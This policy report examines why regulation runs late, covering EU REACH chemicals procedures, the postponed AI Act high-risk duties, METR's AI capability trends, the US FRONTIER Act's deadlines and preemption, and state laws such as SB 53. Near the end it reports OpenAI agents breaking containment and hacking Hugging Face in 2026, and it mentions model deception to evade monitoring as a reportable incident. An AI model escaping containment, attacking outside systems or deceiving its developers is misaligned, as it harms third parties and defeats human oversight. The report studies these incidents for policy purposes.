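Regulating chemicals is closer to what an AI regulator would do daily, because officials apply one statute to many separate cases. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives a scientific opinion, the Commission drafts a measure, and a committee of national officials votes on it. The Commission can restrict a substance, or put it on a list of very dangerous substances that companies may use only with permission.

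The European Commission's *Reply by the Commission to the European Ombudsman's Own initiative inquiry* gives the average time from ECHA's opinion to the Commission's draft, for cases up to November 2023:

| Type of measure | Average | Five fastest | Five slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a substance | 9.9 months | 3 months | 24.9 months |
| Adding a substance to the permission list | 14.9 months | 10 months | 21 months |
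| Granting or refusing permission | 14.5 months | 2.9 months | 34.7 months |

These figures cover only one stage. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups that wants stricter rules, examined 1,109 chemical dossiers for *The Need for Speed*. It concluded that officials need around a decade to gather accurate data and build a case for controls, and that industry regularly challenges them along the way. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, is less critical. Its report *Advancing REACH* concludes that the restriction procedure works well overall but could be faster. Both accounts fit the US evidence that most of the time passes before an agency publishes a proposal.

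A promise to speed up has not helped much. In April 2022 the Commission published a plan to restrict 22 substances or groups of substances. Four years later, seven of the 22 cases had not begun and another seven had stalled, according to a review by the EEB and the legal charity ClientEarth reported in Euro Weekly News' *Spain could feel impact as EU's largest toxic chemicals crackdown falls behind* (2026). The groups put the average delay at about two years.

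Delay directly benefits companies that apply for permission to use a listed substance. If they apply by the deadline, they may keep using it until the Commission decides, without any conditions the final decision might impose. The Commission is supposed to draft that decision within three months but takes 14.5 months on average, which gives the applicant almost a year of extra use. A generic drug maker in the United States, by contrast, can't sell its drug while it waits for approval.

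The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that these delays amounted to maladministration. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, inspected twelve files and could not rule out that some companies were exploiting the system by sending incomplete applications. ECHA's first check confirms only that an applicant has filled in every part of the form. The Commission had once refused late information because accepting it would leave a dangerous substance on the market, which it called "an abuse of process".

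Most of the causes of delay the Commission gave lie inside government. Two of its departments share responsibility for each decision and have to agree. It paused all pending cases while waiting for two court judgments, and national officials often sent their comments late. It also received large batches of applications at once and called the three-month deadline unrealistic. The Ombudsman replied that serious doubts about an application should lead to a refusal rather than a longer wait. Refusals would remove the reason to send weak applications, but they might also force a company with a sound case and poor paperwork to stop production.

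### Why suing buys less time in the EU

A company that wants an EU measure suspended while it sues has to show an arguable case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and an interest that outweighs the public's. Most requests fail on the harm condition. Judges generally hold that financial loss can be compensated later, unless it threatens the company's survival.

In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that sets special duties for the largest online platforms. ByteDance sued in November and asked for a suspension, arguing that the duties could expose secret information about how TikTok profiles its users. In February 2024 the president of the General Court, which hears most companies' cases first, refused because ByteDance had not shown that the information was likely to leak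 or that the harm would be irreparable. ByteDance's duties began on schedule in March, and in July the court dismissed the case under a fast-track procedure.

Amazon did a little better with the Digital Services Act, a separate law on illegal content and other online risks. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the suspension. The rest of the law still applied to Amazon during the suspension.

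A company that wins in court may still not stop a measure. In September 2025 Meta and TikTok persuaded the General Court to annul the Commission decisions that set their supervisory fees under the Digital Services Act. The judges kept the decisions in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct its method. US courts do something similar when they send a rule back to an agency without annulling it.

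Tobacco companies challenged the 2014 directive through an English court, which referred the challenge to the Court of Justice. The judges upheld the directive on 4 May 2016, sixteen days before countries had to apply it. The case took about a year and a half but did not change the directive's timetable.

The General Court and the Court of Justice have each taken about a year and a half on average to decide a case in recent years, so a case that goes through both can take three years. Competition cases often last much longer. Google challenged a 2017 fine over its shopping search results and lost its last appeal in September 2024. A company appealing a fine can usually postpone paying by providing a bank guarantee, but it still has to change its conduct while the case continues.

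A US court can delay a regulation for years, as the Supreme Court did when it stayed the Clean Power Plan. An opponent of an EU law who wants a delay that long would do better to persuade legislators to change the law's start date.

### How the AI Act's high-risk duties slipped

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if people use it for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending or policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Providers must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Frontier AI falls under separate duties for general-purpose models.

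The Act states its duties for high-risk AI systems in broad terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying how to measure it. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards.

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before legislators finished the Act, so the drafters began without a final text. The standards bodies missed their deadline of 30 April 2025, which was fifteen months before most of the duties were to start. They put their first draft, on quality management, out for public comment only at the end of October 2025. That month they adopted emergency measures to speed up the most delayed drafts and aimed to finish by the end of 2026, at least four months after companies would have had to comply.

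The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify digital laws (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Under this "stop-the-clock" proposal, the duties would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, or twelve months after for systems in regulated products. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

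The Parliament and the Council did not want the start date to depend on a later decision. In a May 2026 deal they replaced that mechanism with fixed dates, and the final text kept the compromise, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They chose the latest dates the Commission had offered. The EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

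| Provision | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
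| Ban on AI that generates sexual images without consent | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 | New |

Legislators signed the amendment 231 days after the Commission proposed it, just over a third of the time an average EU law takes. A new date is easier to agree on than new duties, and everyone involved faced the same deadline. They met the deadline with six days to spare. Until then, companies could not be sure that the August date would move, so those that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. Companies that waited avoided this early spending, and some may wait again in 2027.

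The amendment also shows that the EU can add restrictions quickly. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that make such images to the postponement law. The ban took effect about four months after the law did, according to the dates in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

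The postponement can permanently exempt some systems, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless the provider later changes its design significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years, which gives companies a reason to launch before the duties start in December.

### Why common specifications did not fill the gap

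Legislators foresaw that standards might be late, so the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which are technical rules that give the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Commission can do this only if it also expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period.

The Commission could say that the first condition was met from May 2025. It was harder to say that the second was met, because CEN and CENELEC kept promising standards within a year or so. A standards body that keeps promising to finish soon can therefore delay use of the fallback for a long time, intentionally or not.

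Writing common specifications would also have been slow. The Commission would have needed the same technical experts, many of whom were already on the standards committee. It would then have had to consult an advisory forum and get the approval of national officials. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices also allows common specifications, and the Commission did not adopt the first ones until 2020. Once a harmonised standard appears, the Commission has to repeal the specifications that cover the same requirements, so companies might have had to adapt twice.

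Common specifications were still a possible fallback. Independent experts working with the Commission wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in a little over nine months. If the Commission had started on common specifications in May 2025 and worked at the same pace, it could have finished by February 2026, leaving companies six months to prepare. The schedule would have been tight, and the specifications would probably have been less detailed than the standards, but companies would have had official guidance to follow.

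### Industry pressure or missing standards

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that "there is no stop the clock", but four and a half months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

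The other explanation is that companies could not reasonably meet the duties without standards. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider could have tried to show compliance in its own way. But it would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and small firms were least able to bear the consequences of a wrong guess. Governments were not ready either. Many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission had missed its own February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) presents the amendment as a response to acknowledged problems with implementation.

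The general-purpose duties offer a partial test, since the same companies asked to pause both sets of duties at the same time. The duties with official guidance kept their date, while those without it were postponed, which supports the second explanation. But the general-purpose duties were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, and suspending a law is harder than postponing one that has not yet started. The general-purpose duties also fall mostly on a few American companies, whereas the high-risk duties cover thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers that national governments had more reason to protect.

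Late standards would explain roughly eleven of the sixteen months of delay for stand-alone systems. If the standards were ready at the end of 2026 and companies then had the six months to prepare that the Commission had proposed, the duties could have started around July 2027. The other five months are a margin, part of which the Commission may need for checking the standards before they count. For systems in regulated products, the same calculation with twelve months of preparation explains about five of the twelve months of delay.

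Missing standards therefore better explain why the date moved, though pressure from industry and governments probably affected how far it moved. That pressure may also explain why the Commission offered a postponement instead of trying the fallback.

Companies could also have influenced the standards. More than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. But no documents like PMI's appear to have emerged showing that anyone deliberately slowed the drafting. Many of these companies wanted the standards because clear standards make compliance cheaper, and a committee that works by consensus on a new subject can fall behind even if no one stalls it. The Commission's proposal would have given companies a stronger reason to stall, because slower drafting would have delayed their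 duties. The fixed dates remove that reason unless legislators seem willing to move them again.

### The duties that kept their dates

The postponement did not delay the rules for frontier AI. The duties for general-purpose models had started on time the previous August, even though the code of practice meant to explain them was late. The Act required the code by 2 May 2025. Independent experts chaired the work, and about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and advocacy groups, commented on successive drafts. The experts published the final code on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began.

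The Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements on documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. All of these companies must follow the Act whether or not they signed.

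The code was late, but several things kept this from delaying the duties. The Act did not make the duties depend on the code. Fewer companies needed guidance than under the high-risk rules, and the expert chairs could settle disputes without a consensus among the companies. Most of the large developers also had safety frameworks already, so less of the code was new to them.

However, the legislators had made the start more lenient in two ways. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, though this matters little at the frontier, where developers replace their models much faster than that. The Commission also could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, so for a year a provider could break the rules without risking a fine from the Commission. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which supervises these models, used that year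 to collect information and discuss compliance with providers.

The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than a safety team would cost.

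The first reported use of these powers came within about five weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that in early September the Commission asked selected developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name the developers, and five that Euractiv contacted had not replied by publication. If a developer were later ordered to change its model and challenged the order in court, it would probably have to comply while the case continued, as ByteDance did during its own case.

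## Rulemaking time set against the pace of AI

How much a delay such as the EU's sixteen-month postponement matters depends on how far AI advances in that time and whether those advances make the rules fit less well. Researchers measure the pace of AI in several ways, all of which show fast growth. None of these measures tracks danger directly, so they support the claim that AI changes quickly better than the claim that late rules protect people less.

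### What the measures count

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model would complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

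Between 2019 and 2024, the best models' time horizons doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 they have grown almost tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. If that model's horizon was about 16 hours, the longest horizon grew sevenfold in the nine months after GPT-5, doubling every 3.2 months.

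The fastest estimate covers only Anthropic. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic provided internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If horizons doubled every four months or so in the earlier period, Anthropic's are now doubling about every two months.

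*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI has also estimated that the computation used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. Training computation is an input and only an indirect measure of what models can do, but US frontier laws use it to decide which models they cover.

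The time between releases matters most for rules that apply to each new model. From August 2025 to May 2026, METR added five versions of GPT-5 and five Anthropic models to its list, so each company was releasing a new model roughly every two months. METR fell behind and had not yet measured three recent models named on its page.

These numbers need careful interpretation. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. A move from 8 hours to 16 may therefore matter much more for safety than a move from one hour to two, or much less. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the tasks as unrealistic.

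### How much changes during a delay

If a measure doubles every d months, then during a delay of T months it grows by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, horizons double about 2.6 times during an eighteen-month delay, growing nearly sixfold. The table gives the growth factor for other delays and rates.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months (horizons, 2019–2024) | Every 6 months (training computation, at fourfold a year) | Every 4 months (roughly horizons since 2024) | Every 2 months (roughly Anthropic in late 2026) |
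|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 8 | 23 | 512 |
| 30 months | 20 | 32 | 181 | about 33,000 |
| 48 months | 116 | 256 | 4,096 | about 17 million |

A model that can manage a 16-hour task today would, after six months, manage a task of 29 to 128 hours, or roughly four days to three weeks of a person's work. The largest factors in the table aren't forecasts. Doubling every four months for four years would turn 16 hours into about 33 years of one person's work, and nobody has tasks that long to test a model with. The rate also changes, and the best estimate of the doubling time roughly halved within a year.

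Even at the slowest rate in the table, a rule that takes eighteen months to write would apply to models that can do tasks about six times as long as the models available to its drafters could. By every measure here, then, AI changes substantially while agencies write rules. Whether that change makes a rule ineffective depends on what the rule regulates.

### The FRONTIER Act's deadlines

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, is the bill most likely to bring federal rulemaking to frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. In September Trahan and another member, Don Beyer, pressed House leaders to act on AI at once (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push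 for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the text matters mainly as a model for the next Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) orders three rulemakings within 180 days of becoming law:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks;
- licensing rules for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers;
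- criteria for deciding which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be responsible for all three. That office doesn't exist now, and the bill creates it in one line of the definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts. The only fees the bill allows are to cover the cost of registering developers.

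Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had been more generous. It gave similar work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Commerce already runs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the center would have had $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would also build on an existing agency. An amendment that the House Science Committee (2026) drafted in June gives Commerce 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, the federal standards agency.

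The FRONTIER Act saves time in one respect, because the Secretary of Commerce can appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation.

But the bill also requires ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, and 180 days is barely enough for the waiting periods. White House review took about two and a half months for a typical rule in 2025, and a significant rule normally goes through it twice, for a total of about five months. A 30-day comment period takes up the sixth month. That leaves no time to find an Under Secretary, hire staff, draft three rules or read the comments.

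Agencies miss more than half of the deadlines Congress sets, and this one looks harder to meet than most. Based on other agencies' records, three timelines seem more realistic, all counted from the day the bill becomes law.

In the best case, the administration wants the rules and hurries its own reviews. The Under Secretary takes office within two months, borrows from the state laws and the EU's code of practice, and proposes the rules by the eighth month. The final rules come out at 18 months.

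A typical rule would take about 30 months: two to set up the office, ten to prepare a proposal and eighteen to finish the rule. The closest guide to the time needed for a proposal is Commerce's own 2024 reporting proposal, which took more than ten months to prepare although it only required reports. The eighteen months is the average time the EPA took to finish its technical rules on toxic air pollutants after proposing them.

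In a contested case, a developer sues over the finished rules and a court annuls them. Agencies that lost in court in the 1980s took 17 months on average to redo the proceedings, which brings the total to about 47 months. Most rules are never annulled, but annulment is more plausible than usual for a new office that has to defend three technical rules at once.

Independent assessments of developers would come much later than the rules. The duty to hire a licensed verifier starts up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. The verifier then has up to six months to deliver its first report. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. If the first licence takes six months, the first report could arrive two years after the rules are final.

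| Timeline | Rules final | First independent assessment due by | New models per developer before the rules, at one every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline met | 6 months | 30 months | 3 |
| Best case | 18 months | 42 months | 9 |
| Typical case | 30 months | 54 months | 15 |
| Contested case | about 48 months | about 72 months | 24 |

Even if the office met its deadline, the largest developers could go up to two and a half years without a licensed assessor's report. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so officials could delay the assessment duty indefinitely by never granting one.

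### State laws could lapse before the federal duties start

Much of the FRONTIER Act would take effect even if the Under Secretary had not finished the rules. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework a year after the bill became law. They would have to explain how they handle a list of subjects, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, but without the rules there would be no minimum standard for their explanations.

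The preemption clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. It has no start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law, and it has no end date. States could therefore lose their laws before the matching federal duties existed.

| Duty | State law | Federal duty would start | Waits for the new office? |
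|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | One year after the bill becomes law | No, except for minimum standards |
| Report on a new model at release | In force in California | At once | No |
| Report safety incidents to the government | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | When the office opens a reporting channel, due in 180 days | Yes |
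| Yearly outside audit | From January 2028 in Illinois | One year after the bill becomes law | No |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | None | Up to a year after the first licence | Yes |

Suppose Congress passed the same text and it became law on 1 July 2027. California could no longer enforce its framework duty from that day, but the federal duty would not begin until a year later. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold during that year. California and New York would also lose their deadlines for incident reports, while the federal reporting channel would not be due until 28 December 2027. Until then, developers would only have to tell law enforcement, within 24 hours, about incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

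The practical loss might be small at first, because the leading developers would probably not withdraw their published frameworks for a single year. Incident reporting is a bigger worry. Voluntary practice is weakest there, because a company that has just lost control of a model has reasons to keep quiet.

States could try to keep their laws in force by arguing that "new" obligations means only those adopted after the federal act. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the clause targets. A developer would cite the summary in court, and a state that kept enforcing its law would face a lawsuit straight away.

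The bill offers states a share in federal enforcement as compensation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers, but only under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. If the office never wrote those regulations, states could lose their own laws without gaining a role in federal enforcement.

State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the clause's three subjects. That matters because the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections they had included in June.

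The June draft's preemption was broader than the FRONTIER Act's but temporary. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this would have covered California's training data law, which xAI is challenging, and part of a law on labelling AI-made content. The training data law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

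Safety groups attacked the June draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. ARI now wants preemption to be narrow and conditional. The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft, but its preemption is unconditional.

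A three-year limit on preemption also changes who benefits from delay. If the federal rules took 30 months, they would be ready six months before preemption expired, but if they took 48, states could legislate again a year before the rules were ready. A developer that wanted one national standard would then have a reason to help the agency finish, which it would not have under permanent preemption.

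### Which rules go stale

A test named in a rule is probably the first part to go out of date. METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and by May METR was warning that the new tasks could no longer measure the longest time horizons. If an agency had proposed in January that every developer report its score on those tasks, the tasks might have become too easy to measure the leading models before the agency finished reviewing public comments.

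The FRONTIER Act would mostly avoid this problem. Each verifier would propose its own tests and a method for keeping them up to date, so new tests would not need a new rule. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. The minimum requirements for frameworks would be harder to keep current. The Under Secretary would have to review them every year, but any revision would have to go through notice and comment again. If each revision took 18 months, the next review would begin before the last revision was finished.

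Fixed computing thresholds become outdated in two ways. The threshold of 10^26 operations becomes too low to single out the leading models. If training computation grows fourfold a year, the largest models will use sixteen times as much in two years, and ordinary models will cross the threshold. It also becomes too high to identify dangerous models, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, abilities that take 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, an eighth of the threshold.

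The Under Secretary could correct only the first problem, because the bill allows the office to raise the thresholds by rule but never to lower them. The Under Secretary must also consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and gains in algorithmic efficiency are mostly a reason to lower the thresholds. Sponsors may have wanted to assure smaller companies that an official could not pull them into the law later. That is a reasonable aim, but the restriction means only Congress could extend the law to a small, efficient and dangerous model.

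The bill's spending tiers have a similar weakness. Its framework and audit duties cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models internally would be exempt.

The June 2026 executive order instead gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, until 1 August to set up a classified benchmarking process that decides when a system counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Officials can update such a process without a rulemaking, and it is based on what a model can do. But developers can't check a classified test, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it evenly. This secrecy is easier to accept in a voluntary scheme than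 in a law with fines of $1 million a day.

Requirements to assess and report stay relevant longest as AI changes. For example, the FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. This definition is based on what happens and doesn't mention any particular technology.

Even these duties can fall behind if they run on a fixed calendar. At the current pace of releases, a yearly audit would cover about six new models. Reports that a developer must publish with each new model become more frequent as its releases do. Broad duties also let the developer decide what a good assessment is, so a careless one may satisfy the law for years.

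Delay weakens some frontier AI rules but not others. A test requirement may be useless by the time it takes effect. A reporting duty that starts two years late works as well as it would have at the start, but nobody can recover the reports from those two years.

### The case for waiting

Some delay could be good policy. Fast progress in AI weakens the case for delay in some ways but also strengthens it, because rules tend to outlast the knowledge behind them, as OSHA's 1971 silica limit did. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule often want to keep it, and an agency that wants to change it has to repeat the whole procedure. If the EU had quickly adopted the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, it would have had to amend the law to cover general-purpose models.

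Waiting can also produce information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes US states as laboratories testing different approaches to AI law. By 2029, officials could compare Illinois's audits with New York's incident reports and California's published frameworks. They could also learn which tests predict real harm. Nobody knows this well today, so officials writing a federal rule now would have to guess.

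A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose a good rule does a fixed amount of good every month, and a badly designed one does the same amount of harm until officials repair it. A mistake then costs twice the monthly benefit for as long as the repair takes. Waiting is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of a mistake × 2 × months needed to repair it > months of waiting

If a harmful rule takes 30 months to repair, waiting a year breaks even when it lowers the chance of a mistake by 20 percentage points, for example from 50 to 30 percent. If a bad rule is useless rather than harmful, the year has to lower the chance by 40 points. If officials could repair a harmful rule in ten months, a 20-point reduction would justify waiting at most four months. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for rules that are hard to change, such as a computing threshold that officials can only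 raise.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats every month as equal. A catastrophe during the wait would do far more harm than the loss of a month's ordinary benefit, and no later rule could undo it, so even a small chance of one can outweigh a large improvement in drafting. This argument will not convince someone who thinks current models pose little catastrophic risk, and much of the disagreement over timing comes from differing judgements of that risk. METR's estimates are only indirect evidence about it.

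Officials also learn little from waiting if nobody has to report anything. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would end the states' experiments the day it took effect, so supporters of waiting have a good reason to oppose it. ARI argues that a private market for independent assurance doesn't exist yet and will take time to develop, so the government should do the checking itself at first. On that view, a shortage of qualified auditors is a reason to delay licensing them, but not to leave developers unchecked.

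The strongest argument for waiting therefore applies much more to tests and thresholds than to reports, which supply the evidence needed for better tests. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to send Congress a yearly summary of safety incidents, the first by 1 January 2028. If the bill had become law when its sponsors introduced it, that summary could have covered almost a year of reports. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the reporting channel would not be due until four days before the first summary, and Congress would have to wait until January 2029 for a full year of incidents.

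## Designing AI safety rules that lose less to delay

Legislators can decide which parts of an AI law must wait for an agency, what happens if the agency is late, and how long a lawsuit can keep a duty from applying. Each choice protects against some kinds of delay but usually makes the rules less accurate, less open to public participation or more likely to be struck down in court. Frontier AI law is too new to show how well most of these designs work, so the evidence comes mainly from older areas of regulation such as hazardous waste, medical billing and aviation.

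### Duties written into the statute

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties in the statute itself, so opponents have no agency rule to flood with comments or challenge in court. Some duties still require the state to provide something, but only a form or a reporting channel. The table is based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act.

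| Duty | State | What officials have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Both | Nothing |
| Publish a report with each new model | Both | Nothing |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Both | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents | Both | A reporting channel |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Both | A confidential channel, and in New York consent to any other schedule |
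| File a disclosure statement | New York | A form |

Developers in either state might still have to report if the reporting channel is late, because the statutes require them to report to the office and don't make the channel a condition. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report would not begin until the channel was in place.

A form or submission channel takes much less time to prepare than a rule. New York's governor announced the AI office's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, 102 days before the law was due to apply (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), yet the office opened registration in November as planned. It could hardly have drafted rules, taken comments and issued final versions in the same time. It also can't write rules until 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026, *Rulemaking authority*), so the duties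 had to work without them. New York bills large developers for the office's running costs, which makes it harder for opponents to cut off its funding.

The main drawback is that a mistake in the statute remains until legislators fix it. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 counts loss of control of a model or theft of its weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and New York's statute has the same conditions.

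California's Department of Technology advises legislators each year on keeping definitions current, but its advice doesn't cover this definition, only those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

The procedure is also slow for the definitions it does cover. The California Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department considered only public input that arrived before 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If legislators acted on the report in 2027, the change would normally apply from January 2028, nineteen months after the deadline for input. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, the largest models would use nine times as much by then as they did at the deadline.

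California's attorney general used other powers. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). But officials can start an investigation only once they know that something has happened, and the purpose of incident reports is to inform them.

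*Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and Ziosi adds that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. This approach depends on legislators revisiting the statute, and the Hugging Face case gives them a specific reason to.

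Opponents can also win concessions while legislators are writing or amending the statute. New York's amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, and a repeat violation $3 million. A duty that skips rulemaking may save years but still start out weaker than its sponsors intended.

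### Thresholds that officials can change

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations by delegated act, without a new law. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission would normally consult national experts and publish a draft for four weeks of comment, and the Parliament and the Council would then have three to six months to object. If drafting took six months, the process would take 10 to 13 months, compared with 21 for the average EU law.

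The Commission can act faster on a single model by designating it as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. That prevents repeated filings like those with which ViroPharma delayed generic copies of its drug.

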